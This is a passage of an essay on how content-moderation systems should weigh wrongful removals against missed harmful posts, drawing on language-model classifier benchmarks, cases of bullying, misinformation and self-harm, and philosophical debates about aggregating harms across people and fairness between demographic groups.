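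Reliable figures on how often platforms make these mistakes are hard to find. After complaints about closed channels in November 2025, YouTube reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels they concerned. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that the company upheld the vast majority of its decisions and reversed only a handful. Mistakes may be rare, but YouTube was reviewing its own work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That ceiling would allow 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. The denominator includes harmless posts that no filter would consider removing, so a publisher can't use the percentage to judge how likely a removal is to be a mistake.

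The costs also vary from post to post. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) looks at posts that link two otherwise separate communities. Missing a dangerous one lets it spread into a community it might not have reached, and removing a useful one cuts off cooperation between the communities. If both errors are five times as bad for such a post, c and the threshold stay the same, but the platform has five times as much reason to have a person check it.

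### Better classifiers

Publishers and consumers disagree about where to set a given filter's threshold, but a better filter can help both. Suppose new software sorts the same 400 posts into bands with 1%, 10%, 90% and 99% spam. Removing the top two bands wrongly removes 11 legitimate posts and misses 11 spam posts, instead of 35 of each. Removing only the top band, or the top three, also produces fewer errors of both kinds than it did before.

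People who disagreed about c will still disagree. A platform that weights false positives ten times as heavily as false negatives should still remove one band, and a platform with the opposite weighting should still remove three.

Improving the filter doesn't always help publishers either. Suppose a filter gives each of the 400 posts a 50% chance of being spam. With c = 0.1, the platform removes nothing. If it switches to the original four-band filter, it removes the top band, which spares consumers 95 spam posts but also removes five legitimate ones. The total cost falls from 200 to 155, but the publishers of those five posts are worse off than they were with the uninformative filter.

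Companies have reported improvements on both kinds of error. Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) describes a change to Gmail's spam filter that raised the detection rate by 38% and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, AI systems caught more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

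*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, such as hate speech and dangerous requests. Five of the nine general-purpose models made more of both errors than some other model. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, so both publishers and consumers would be better off with Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the other four models. Its last column, calculated from the two error rates, gives the values of c for which each model has the lowest total cost on these items.

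| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Lowest cost when c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | Below 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.83 to 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | Above 7.2 |

A platform can discard the other five without asking whose interests matter more. To choose among these four, it needs a value for c.

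The platform also needs to know how common harmful posts are. If only 2% of 10,000 posts are harmful, GPT-4.1 mini would catch 150 of the 200 harmful posts but flag 559 harmless ones, so almost four out of five flags would be wrong. Publishers would bear most of the errors even with this model, the most lenient in the table. The platform could reduce their losses if it acted only on flags the model was very confident about.

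Human review can also help both publishers and consumers, but it can harm the reviewers. When Hu set aside the half of the items about which Gemma-2-9B was least confident, the model's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. People then have to read the items set aside, and *Lost in Moderation* (2025) notes that those who do this work can suffer severe mental health problems while earning as little as $1.80 an hour.

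### The targets of harassment

Bakalar and colleagues mention that the target of a bullying post may not be among its intended readers. For example, students might share jokes about a classmate in a group she doesn't belong to. The publisher enjoys the post, and perhaps the consumers do too. If the platform considered only those two parties, the harm from a missed case would count as almost zero, and the platform would hardly ever remove such a post.

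The calculation changes when it includes the harm to the classmate. If leaving up a bullying post harms her 20 times as much as wrongly removing a harmless joke harms its publisher, then c is 20 and the threshold is just under 5%. The platform would then remove many harmless jokes. Someone might object that 20 is too high, or that the platform should question the publisher before acting. Either way, the dispute is between the publisher and the classmate, and a survey of how satisfied consumers are with their feeds would not measure what is at stake for either of them.

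Targets also publish posts, so a filter can fail them both as readers and as writers. *Lost in Moderation* cites earlier research on platforms wrongly censoring posts about disability. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents, while OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. A disabled woman who writes about her life online has reason to fear both mistakes. Lowering the threshold protects her from attacks but makes the platform more likely to remove her own posts. Unlike the cancer patient, she faces the two errors in decisions about different posts. A platform could therefore help her in both roles by getting better at telling attacks on disabled people from disabled people's accounts of their own lives.

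### Misinformation

*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) identifies four parties to a decision about a possibly false claim. Three come from Kay Mathiesen's work on justice in information services: the *source* who publishes the claim, the *subject* it is about, and the *seekers* who want information on the topic. Neumann and colleagues add the *sources of evidence*, such as users who report the claim and fact-checkers who investigate it. A false positive here is a true claim that the platform labels or removes, and a false negative is a false claim that it leaves alone.

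| Party | Harm from a false positive | Harm from a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Loses readers and credibility | Usually none |
| Subject | Loses a fair account of herself, if the claim gave one | Suffers damage to her reputation |
| Seekers | Lose accurate information | Believe something untrue |
| Sources of evidence | See the platform disregard evidence that the claim was true | See the platform disregard evidence that it was false |

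The harm to subjects can be extreme. Neumann and colleagues cite a mob that murdered people because of WhatsApp rumours about them.

Seekers are in much the same position as the chemotherapy patient. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine doesn't know if a claim that it is dangerous is true. If the claim is true and the platform removes it, she may take the medicine, and if it is false and the platform leaves it up, she may refuse a treatment she needs. She therefore wants the platform to get the answer right. The subject of a personal accusation often knows whether it is true, so if she is innocent, she fears only a false negative. An honest source who has checked the facts fears only a false positive.

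Publishers and consumers can belong to the same group, and helping the group's publishers can hurt its consumers. Neumann and colleagues describe how conservative publishers complained that Facebook's misinformation labels were biased, and Facebook reportedly responded by relaxing its standards for some of those publishers. Conservative readers then became more likely to see false claims without a warning.

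The harm an error does also depends on the stage at which it occurs. Software first picks out claims worth checking, then searches for evidence, and finally gives a verdict. Wrongly picking out a true claim at the first stage wastes some checking time but doesn't harm the claim's source if the verdict is correct. If the software misses a false claim at this stage, nobody checks it. A platform with enough fact-checkers should therefore use a lower threshold for checking a claim than for labelling it false. If fact-checkers are scarce, each needless check delays another, as in the clinic with too few places.

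### Posts about self-harm

When someone posts about harming herself, she may also be the person most at risk. The post might bring her support or make her feel worse, and she may not know which. Like the cancer patient, she risks both errors in a single decision, because the platform might remove a post that would have helped her or leave up one that harms her.

Evidence suggests that both benefit and harm are common among people who post about self-harm or suicide. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content*, a national survey, included 145 people who had posted such content. About 34% found posting helpful and 22% found it harmful. About 32% said it had stopped them from harming themselves, while 26% said it had increased their desire to do so. These are people's own accounts of their posting as a whole, so a platform can't use them to decide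 which posts to remove.

Readers also have a stake. *I Want to Be Stepping in More*, a study of professional forum moderators, found that all of them felt a tension between letting users disclose a crisis, which users must do to get help, and protecting other users from the disclosure. Some people who post feel this tension too. In *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content*, a study of 14 people, five had posted early on to seek help or ways to stay safe, while three kept their posts from the public, partly for fear of harming others.

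Counting the effects on readers can move the threshold in either direction. Suppose wrongly removing a post does its author 1 unit of harm and wrongly leaving it up does her 2. Considering only her, the platform should remove posts with more than a 33% chance of being harmful. If a harmful post also does its readers 3 units of harm in total, the ratio c rises from 2 to 5 and the threshold falls to 17%. But readers in similar trouble may find comfort in a helpful post. If removing it does them 1 unit of harm, c falls to 5/2 and the threshold rises to 29%. A post with a 25% chance of being harmful should therefore come down only in the second case.

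A post may help the person who writes it but endanger someone who reads it. That calculation leaves out such cases because it assumes that a post harms either everyone or no one. In these cases, the platform needs separate estimates of the effects on the author and on readers, just as a hospital must separate a patient's danger to himself from his danger to others. It can also look for a response that serves both. The forum moderators sometimes edit a post instead of deleting it, which can remove the details most likely to endanger readers and keep the request for help.

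The threshold for offering the author support should be much lower than the threshold for removing her post. An unneeded message about a helpline might harm her by only 0.05, while failing to offer help when she needs it might harm her by 2. Then c is 40, and the platform should show the message whenever the chance that she needs help exceeds about 2.4%. Platforms including Meta changed their policies on self-harm in 2019, restricting some content and directing users to sources of help. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, point out that researchers have yet to evaluate the effects fully, so platforms still have to guess at several of these harms.

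## Whether costs to different people can be added together

A platform that chooses c measures publishers' and consumers' losses on one scale and adds them. A patient does something similar when she accepts a likely small harm to herself to avoid a less likely large one, and hardly anyone objects. But many people object when someone imposes a loss on one person because others gain more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* traces the difference to the idea that gains and losses within a life go to the same person, while those across lives go to different people.

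### The separateness of persons

John Rawls made this thought into an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most well-being in total. His argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) has roughly these steps:

1. One person may reasonably accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain to herself.
2. What makes this reasonable is that the person who bears the loss also gets the gain.
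3. Utilitarianism applies the same rule to a whole society, and so accepts one person's loss whenever other people gain more.
4. A society is not a person. When one member loses and another gains, nobody has both the loss and the gain.
5. The reason that justifies the trade within one life is therefore missing when the trade is between lives.

Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but no social being exists that could suffer through one citizen and later benefit through another. Sacrificing someone for the general good uses that person to benefit others. Nozick inferred that individuals have rights that nobody may override to produce a greater total benefit. Rawls inferred that a society's basic institutions should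 first protect equal liberties and then allow only those inequalities that help the worst off.

Calculating a spam filter's total cost as FP + c × FN is an example of the third step. The total falls whenever consumers gain more than publishers lose, even though they are different people. For a chemotherapy patient, the same formula compares two possible futures of one woman, so the second step holds.

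However, the objection rules out only one reason for the trade, and another might still justify it. Leaving spam up also makes some people worse off for the sake of others, so the platform can't avoid the problem by doing nothing. Nozick's complaint about using people doesn't fit a filter well, because the removal of a legitimate post is a side effect of removing spam, and consumers gain nothing from it.

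Someone who adds up costs can also agree that persons are separate. According to *Competing Claims and Separate Persons* (2012), a blog post that defends judging acts by their consequences, a moral theory respects separateness if it values each individual for their own sake. A manager who thought this way would still choose the same threshold, but she would regret the harm to a particular publisher and wouldn't regard consumers' gains as cancelling it.

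### One child or two

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve offer a case in which separateness does change the decision. A young adult is about to develop an impairment that is equally likely to be slight or very severe. A stranger has to choose a treatment before anyone knows which it will be. One treatment would completely cure the slight impairment. The other would make the very severe one somewhat less bad, so that she could sit up all day but would still need help to move about. People who imagine themselves in her position tend to be indifferent between the two treatments, so the stranger may reasonably choose either on her behalf.

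Now suppose there are two people, one certain to have the slight impairment and the other certain to have the very severe one, and the stranger can treat only one of them. The possible benefits are the same size as before, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve hold that indifference is no longer reasonable and that the stranger should help the person who will be worse off.

Their later chapter restates the argument with numbers, adapting an example by Thomas Nagel. A parent of two has to move either to the city, which has medical facilities for the disabled child, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would thrive.

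| | Well-being if healthy | Well-being if disabled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

If the parent has one child, Cathy, with an even chance of disability, the columns describe her two possible futures. The suburb is slightly better for her on average, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, think the parent may choose it. Even if Cathy turns out to be disabled, the parent can truthfully tell her that the suburb offered her better prospects. If the parent has two children, healthy Ann and disabled Ben, the columns describe two actual lives. Nobody can say the same to Ben, because the suburb had no chance of being better for him. He also has a competing claim, since he is worse off than Ann and the city would help him nearly as much as the suburb would help her.

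The chemotherapy patient is in Cathy's position. The publisher of a legitimate post resembles Ben in one respect, because a stricter filter offers her almost no prospect of gain. But Ben's loss is certain, while she only risks having her post removed. Her position is closer to Edmund's in another of Otsuka and Voorhoeve's examples. Edmund and his sister Denise would each do moderately well in the city, at 60 points. If they move to the suburb, the school there may turn out to be good, which would raise a child's score by a little over 10 points, or poor, which would lower it by 10. In one version Denise faces both the chance of the gain and the risk of the loss, and in the other she has the chance and Edmund has the risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that if the possible gain exceeds the possible loss by just enough to justify moving when both concern Denise, it isn't enough to justify moving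 when Edmund bears the risk.

But the comparison is loose because Edmund would end up worse off than Denise, while a publisher might not end up worse off than the consumers. A famous creator who loses one video is still much better off than a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent post that the filter missed. Separateness may explain why consumers' larger gain doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that publishers' interests should take priority.

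The medical side of the comparison is also inexact, because a clinic treats many patients. Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe two children, Frank and Gwyneth, one of whom will be disabled, but nobody knows which. Living in a suburb would give each child better expected prospects than living in a city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would still choose the city, because one child is sure to end up badly off and to have a claim against the other.

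A similar conflict exists among the six women in the chemotherapy example whose chance of cancer is 17%. With c = 4, the expected harm to each woman is 0.83 with treatment and 0.67 without it, so all six would decline treatment. But one of them has cancer. Treating all six would spare her a harm of 4 and impose a harm of 1 on each of the other five. If her claim counts for more because she will be much worse off than they are, the doctor has some reason to treat all six, even though each would prefer not to be treated.

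That sounds wrong, mainly because the doctor can ask them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's examples are about young teenagers, whose parents decide for them. The conflict is harder to dismiss when a hospital sets a default for patients it cannot consult.

### Parfit on priority for the worse off

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, denies that the one-person and two-person cases differ as much as Otsuka and Voorhoeve suppose. According to the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. The extra weight depends on how badly off the recipients are in absolute terms, not on how they compare with other people. Parfit compares them to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, whether or not anyone is below them.

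Suppose Tom is equally likely to be very badly off, at level 10, or very well off, at level 80. We can do something that would raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, or something that would raise him from 80 to 91 if he is well off. We can't ask him which he would prefer. The second act has a slightly larger average benefit, but Parfit would choose the first. The first act is worse for Tom only "expectably", since there is an even chance that it will in fact be better for him, and in that case he needs the help most.

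Parfit then adds another person, Ted, and supposes that one of the two will be well off and the other badly off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would now help whoever is badly off. But Tom's prospects haven't changed, so Parfit asks why Tom's complaint about getting no help would be justified in this case and not when he was alone.

Parfit argues that someone who has to choose for an unconscious patient should be cautious and avoid some gambles that the patient could rationally take for himself. If the patient is awake and prefers the gamble, the doctor should respect his choice. This is Parfit's reply to the objection that his view would require forcing treatments on people against their interests.

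Parfit also tries to explain why a trade can be acceptable within one life and wrong between two. Jack can have a treatment that lets him live to 70, or one that gives him equal chances of dying at 60 or at 90. The gamble gives him a life expectancy of 75. Suppose this gain is just large enough to justify the gamble. Jill will live to 70 either way. In a second version, the gamble has equal chances of making Jack die at 60 instead of 70 or letting Jill live to 90 instead of 70. Jack's life expectancy is now 65 and Jill's is 80. The total is 145 in both versions, but in the second, more of the expected years go to the person with better prospects. If priority applies to people's prospects as well as to how their lives turn out, the gamble is harder to justify in the second version.

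Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this mixed view more plausible than versions that give priority only to prospects or only to outcomes, but still object that it sometimes requires a parent to choose against the interests of an only child. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) replies to their original argument by claiming that priority for the worse off is itself a plausible response to the separateness of persons. *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) goes further and argues that separateness plays no role in the dispute, because the case against the Priority View depends on intuitions about the worse off.

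The disagreement matters less for a filter than for a clinic. Parfit, Otsuka and Voorhoeve would all refuse to ruin a badly off publisher merely because better-off consumers gained slightly more in total. They disagree about the clinic. If a doctor gave missed cancers twice the weight that the patients themselves give them, c would rise from 4 to 8 and the threshold would fall from 20% to 11%, so she would treat the women at 17% risk. Parfit could accept something like this for patients who cannot say what they want, while Otsuka and Voorhoeve would object that treatment is a bad bet for each patient considered on her own.

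### Choosing without knowing one's role

The economist John Harsanyi defended adding costs up by imagining a person who must choose a policy for everyone without knowing who she will be. She has an equal chance of being anyone the policy affects. If there are n people and their costs are x₁ to xₙ, her expected cost is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n,

which is the total cost divided by a fixed number. Whatever minimises the total also minimises her expected cost, so she would choose it out of self-interest, and her ignorance would make the choice impartial. (The costs have to reflect her attitude to risk already. If she dreads a ruinous loss more than 50 losses one fiftieth of its size, the ruinous loss must count for more than 50 of them.)

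The chemotherapy patient doesn't have to imagine this ignorance, but a publisher has to pretend not to know something that she does know.

In the four-band example, removing the second band spares consumers 70 spam posts and takes down 30 legitimate ones. We count each error as one unit and assume that the platform has 100 users.

| | Everyone posts and reads equally | Ten users write all the legitimate posts, and everyone reads |
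|---|---|---|
| Gain to each user from less spam | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loss to each person who posts | 0.3 | 3 |
| Net result for those who post | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| Net result for those who only read | (nobody) | +0.7 |
| Average over all users | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Harsanyi's chooser would remove the band on both platforms, because her expected gain is 0.4 on each. Where everybody posts equally, each user actually gains 0.4 and could accept the policy for selfish reasons. Where ten people do all the posting, each of them loses 2.3 and can expect to lose again next month, because the equal chance of being any user, which justified the policy, exists only in the thought experiment.

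A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the thought experiment is meant to remove the bias that comes from a publisher knowing her role, and that the predictability of her losses doesn't make them matter more to an impartial judge. That is a good answer to a publisher who wants special treatment, but it doesn't give her any prospect of gain, which is what made the trade acceptable for the patient. Parfit, following T. M. Scanlon, considers someone who bears a great burden so that many better-off people can have small benefits. It isn't enough to tell her that she would have agreed if she'd had an equal chance of being anyone. Parfit adds that the argument can give utilitarianism little support, because self-interest combined with impartiality is already close to the utilitarian conclusion.

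Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but he assumed they didn't know the odds either. He thought they would then make the worst position as good as possible. On the platform where only ten people post, they would look at what happens to a publisher and reject removing the second band, even though removing it lowers the total cost.

How far Harsanyi's argument applies to a real platform therefore depends partly on who posts. The argument is fairly strong for a neighbourhood forum whose members all write and read, and weaker for a video site where a few professionals post most of what everyone else watches.

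### Many small harms against one large one

When costs are added together, small costs to many people can outweigh a large cost to one person. Suppose that wrongly closing an account costs its honest owner 50 units, and that a spam account costs each person who sees it 0.01 units, for a few wasted seconds. If a million people see the spam account, leaving it open costs 10,000 units. Then c is 200, and the platform should close any account with more than a 0.5% chance of being spam. (This ignores what viewers would lose when an honest account disappears.) Of every 200 accounts closed at that threshold, 199 would belong to honest owners, who would lose them to spare each viewer a few seconds on the one spam account.

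Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the standard example against adding together costs to different people. Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the station waits. Scanlon holds that the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

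His reason is that a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it, and each person's objection must be considered separately. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. The viewers can't combine their objections into one as strong as Jones's.

Giving extra weight to the worse off only raises the number of small harms needed to outweigh a severe one. Parfit imagines one world in which 15 people suffer agony for a hundred years each, and another in which a billion people suffer it for one minute each. The second contains slightly more suffering in total, but Parfit judges the first to be worse because the people suffering in it are so much worse off. But as long as the extra weight is finite, the second world would be worse if enough people suffered for a minute.

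Refusing to add up harms at all also has a drawback, because it would forbid a hospital to prevent paraplegia in a million people if it could prevent one death instead. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a compromise in which claims can be added together only if they are strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. The decision-maker discards the claims that are too weak and then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum of the remaining claims.

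Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by considering how much a person may favour herself. Someone about to become paraplegic may use her own medicine to save herself even if a stranger will die without it, but someone with a headache may not. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to a death, and enough cases of it can outweigh one death, while no number of headaches can.

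Many people seem to agree. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, most of them philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. In it, 64% said enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but no number of mild headaches could. Only 4% said enough of either could, as utilitarianism implies, and 31% said no number of either could. In *How Do People Balance Death Against Lesser Burdens?*, Voorhoeve and Luptakova (2021) put similar dilemmas to a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom. An overwhelming majority held views that didn't fit the standard principles for allocating health resources, under which enough very minor burdens can outweigh a death.

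Under Voorhoeve's test, viewers' annoyance counts against the owner's loss of her account only if a viewer could insist on saving himself a few seconds even though a stranger would lose her livelihood. He couldn't, so even a million viewers' annoyance doesn't count. If the spam were a fraud that took people's savings, their claims would be relevant and their number would matter. Relevance can also depend on the penalty, since a viewer's irritation may be relevant to a publisher's loss of a single careless post but not to the loss of her account.

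The same reasoning can work against publishers. In the example of the jokes about a classmate, suppose c is 20 and each of 100 posts has a 1% chance of being the bullying one. Removing them all spares the classmate 20 units of harm, while 99 people who posted harmless jokes lose one unit each. If these harms are added together, the platform should leave the posts up. But if the harm to her is grave, such as being driven out of her school, no author could insist on keeping his joke up when that would mean she suffers it. On Voorhoeve's view, the platform should then remove all 100 posts, or even 10,000 if that were the only way to catch the bullying one.

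Few people would want a platform to delete 9,999 jokes to catch one attack, and there are two ways to resist the conclusion that it should. One is to check how the small losses are spread. If the filter removes one joke from each of 9,999 people, each has a trivial complaint. If it removes hundreds of posts by the same comedian, the losses add up for one person, and his complaint may well be serious enough to weigh against the claim of the person attacked. To distinguish these cases, a platform would have to count errors by person rather than by post.

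The other is to take account of risk. A platform setting a threshold doesn't know whose account it will wrongly close. If it will wrongly close one in 100,000 honest accounts, each owner's expected loss is 50/100,000, or 0.0005 units, which is less than the 0.01 that a single viewer saves by not seeing one spam account. The owners have only weak claims if we judge by their prospects, but one of them has a strong claim if we judge by what will happen. Scanlon accepts that people may carry on useful activities that will predictably injure someone, provided they take reasonable precautions. Otherwise nobody would be allowed to build a transmitter.

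Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, suggests how to deal with the two perspectives. Expected benefits can justify a decision when nobody knows more, but a decision-maker who can find out more should do so. This is a strong reason for a platform to examine appeals properly. Once the owner of a closed account has shown that she is honest, she is in much the same position as Jones, rather than being one of 100,000 people with a tiny risk, and helping her would take some of a reviewer's time.

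John Halstead calls Voorhoeve's compromise ad hoc, a mixture of two incompatible approaches adjusted to give the answers people already want. Another objection is that it makes the priority between two claims depend on what other options are available. Suppose a platform's staff can deal with either 10,000 complaints about annoying posts or 50 wrongly removed videos, and the complaints take priority because there are so many of them. If one ruined livelihood is added as a third option, the complaints become too weak to count, and the videos now rank above them. Voorhoeve defends the view against both objections.

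The philosopher Dale Dorsey instead draws the line at harms that interfere with a person's life projects. On his account, no amount of irritation among viewers could outweigh the loss of a professional video-maker's channel. Schönherr, in *Still Lives for Headaches*, rejects both accounts and regards thresholds like Dorsey's as broadly implausible. One difficulty is that harms vary by degrees, so a channel just below the threshold would lose all protection.

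### Running the rules on one case

These arguments lead to different decisions for a platform. Suppose it has a batch of suspect accounts that 10,000 viewers will see unless it acts. It can leave the accounts alone. It can restrict them to their existing followers on fairly weak evidence, which would wrongly restrict ten honest publishers. Or it can close the most suspicious ones, which would remove all the spam but wrongly close one honest account.

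| Policy | Loss to honest publishers | Loss to each viewer | Total | Largest loss to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Restrict | 10 × 2 | 0.004 | 60 | 2 |
| Close | 1 × 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Closing accounts gives the lowest unweighted total. A platform that thought publishers' losses mattered more could multiply them by a *welfare weight*, a number for how much a unit of benefit to one person counts compared with a unit to another. Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe proposed in 2021 that people should use such weights to judge algorithms by their effects on individuals' welfare, instead of only comparing groups' error rates. With a weight of 2 for publishers, closing accounts and leaving them alone each cost 100, while restricting them costs 80, so the platform should restrict them.

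Welfare weights can go to anyone for any reason, but priority for the worse off makes a person's weight depend on how badly off they are. Suppose that everyone starts out equally well off and that each unit of loss beyond a person's first five counts double. The total weighted loss from closing the accounts is then 5 + 45 × 2 = 95, while the totals for leaving them alone and restricting them are still 100 and 60. The most extreme form, which philosophers call maximin, gives the worst-off person absolute priority. Under maximin, the platform should leave the accounts alone, since no one would then lose more than 0.01.

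It could instead limit what any one person bears, say to 5 units, and choose the option with the lowest total within that limit. This rules out closing accounts, so the choice would be restriction. The next table adds a version of the case with ten times as many viewers, each of whom loses as much as before.

| Rule | 10,000 viewers | 100,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | Close | Close |
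| Publishers' losses count double | Restrict | Close |
| Losses beyond 5 units count double | Restrict | Close |
| Smallest loss to the worst-off person | Leave | Leave |
| No one loses more than 5 units | Restrict | Restrict |

With 100,000 viewers, leaving the accounts alone causes a total loss of 1,000 units and restricting them causes 420, so doubling one publisher's loss no longer changes which option is better. Her loss would have to count more than 13 times as much as a viewer's to change that, and more than 133 times as much with a million viewers. A fixed weight therefore can't protect individuals from being outweighed by large audiences. Maximin does protect them, but it ignores the size of the audience, so a platform following it would leave the spam up for a billion viewers to spare one publisher a two-unit loss.

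The limit of 5 units avoids both results, but someone has to choose it. A limit below 2 would require the platform to leave the accounts alone, and a limit of 50 would allow it to close them. A filter that can close accounts also cannot guarantee that it will never close an honest one. To keep within the limit, the platform has to use penalties that do limited harm to someone wrongly penalized, or that it can reverse in time.

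Designers face similar choices when they compare demographic groups. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, distinguish utilitarian designers, who minimise the error over the whole population, from Rawlsian designers, who minimise the higher of two groups' error rates, and egalitarian designers, who minimise the gap between them. All three use average errors. If publishers were one of the groups, the error against the owner of the closed account would count only as part of the group's average, and a Rawlsian designer could close her account while making publishers as a group better off.

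Evidence about public opinion can suggest how large a priority weight should be, though it can't show that the weight is right. NICE, which advises the English health service on what to fund, gives more weight to treatments for severe conditions. OHE, a British health economics research organisation, found that the public would start doing so at much lower levels of severity than NICE does. People valued helping sicker patients more, but this extra value levelled off at about 1.7 times the ordinary value. A weight of 1.7 for publishers would change the platform's decision in the smaller version, where any weight above 1.33 favours restriction, but not in the larger one.

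Compensation could change the decision more than any of these weights. Suppose the platform closes the accounts, discovers its mistake and pays the honest publisher enough to make up for her loss of 50 units. If it spread this amount over 10,000 viewers, for example through slightly more advertising, each would lose 0.005 units, half of what they would have lost from the spam. Compared with leaving the accounts alone, every viewer would be better off and the publisher would be no worse off. She would have received a gain that made up for her loss, as in the second step of Rawls's argument. But this works only if money can replace what she lost and the platform discovers its mistake.

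## Comparing demographic groups within a moderation system

A platform whose errors fall on different people must decide how much a wrongful removal should count against a missed piece of abuse. It must also ask whether its system strikes that balance in the same way for women and men, or for black and white users. Data can do more to settle the second question, because once the platform has chosen c, it can measure whether its decisions follow that choice for each group.

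### Equal costs and equal thresholds

The formula that Bakalar and colleagues use for posts from publishers in group *a* to consumers in group *b*, FP(a, b) + c(a, b) × FN(a, b), has the same form as the cost for a whole population. The same derivation therefore gives the best threshold for those posts:

t(a, b) = 1/(1 + c(a, b)).

Here c(a, b) compares the harm to a consumer in *b* who sees an abusive post from *a* with the harm to a publisher in *a* whose legitimate post never reaches that consumer. How much abuse group *a* publishes doesn't enter into it. With women and men as the groups, there are four values of c and four thresholds. (A platform can use all four only if it filters each person's feed separately. If it deletes a post for everyone, the post gets a single threshold, and c has to reflect all of its readers.)

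Bakalar and colleagues conclude that the system should apply the same implied threshold to every group if false positives are equally harmful across groups and false negatives are too. But a platform might decide that wrongful removals do more harm to women, or that one group's abusive posts are more likely to lead to violence, and then the thresholds should differ. Bakalar and colleagues want people to make that choice openly, with expert advice, rather than let it arise as a side effect of a statistical rule.

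As in the clinic, an auditor can also calculate c from the thresholds. Suppose a platform removes men's posts when they have at least an 80% chance of being bullying, but women's posts when the chance is at least 60%. Then c is 0.25 for men and 0.67 for women. The platform would leave up four bullying posts to avoid removing one legitimate post by a man, but only 1.5 to avoid removing one by a woman. Unless there is a reason for that difference, the filter is too strict with women or too lenient with men.

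### What equal error rates would require

Bakalar and colleagues don't compare the groups' error rates, although many researchers would. An invented example shows their reason. Two groups publish 1,000 posts each, and c is 0.5, so the threshold is 67%.

| Chance of bullying | Group A's posts (bullying) | Group B's posts (bullying) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 (0) | 900 (0) | Leave up |
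| 50% | 100 (50) | 50 (25) | Leave up |
| 80% | 100 (80) | 50 (40) | Remove |
| All | 1,000 (130) | 1,000 (65) | |

The filter misses 38% of the bullying in each group. It wrongly removes 20 of group A's 870 legitimate posts, or 2.3%, and 10 of group B's 935, or 1.1%. A's false positive rate is about twice as high as B's, even though posts with the same risk get the same treatment.

To bring A's rate down to B's, the platform would have to leave up about half of A's posts at the 80% level. That would save about 10 legitimate posts and leave up about 40 that bully someone. With c = 0.5, the harm is about 20 and the benefit about 10. A platform could justify the change only by holding that bullying matters less when it comes from group A. Equal error rates usually require this kind of leniency towards the group that posts more harassment, or extra strictness towards the other group. (Bakalar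 and colleagues note that the direction can reverse if the scores have several separate peaks, a pattern they have not seen in practice.)

The objection to this change is that the people whom group A bullies would get less protection than the people whom group B bullies. The objection to levelling down doesn't apply here, because the change helps A's publishers, whereas moving one sex off the shared threshold in the cancer clinic helped nobody.

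Error rates also depend on posts that no filter would remove. If B's members publish another 1,000 birthday greetings, the group's false positive rate falls from 1.1% to 0.5%, even though the filter treats their borderline posts the same as before. Bakalar and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable for a fairness measure to depend on how often a group's members wish each other a happy birthday.

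Bad actors could exploit this if the platform has promised equal false negative rates. Suppose some members of group A post 200 blatant attacks and the filter catches them all. A's false negative rate falls from 38% to 15%. To make the groups' rates equal again, the platform would have to either raise A's rate back to 38% or lower B's to 15%. Raising A's would mean missing another 77 bullying posts by leaving up 96 of A's 100 posts at the 80% level. Lowering B's would mean removing about 30 of B's posts at the 50% level, half of them legitimate.

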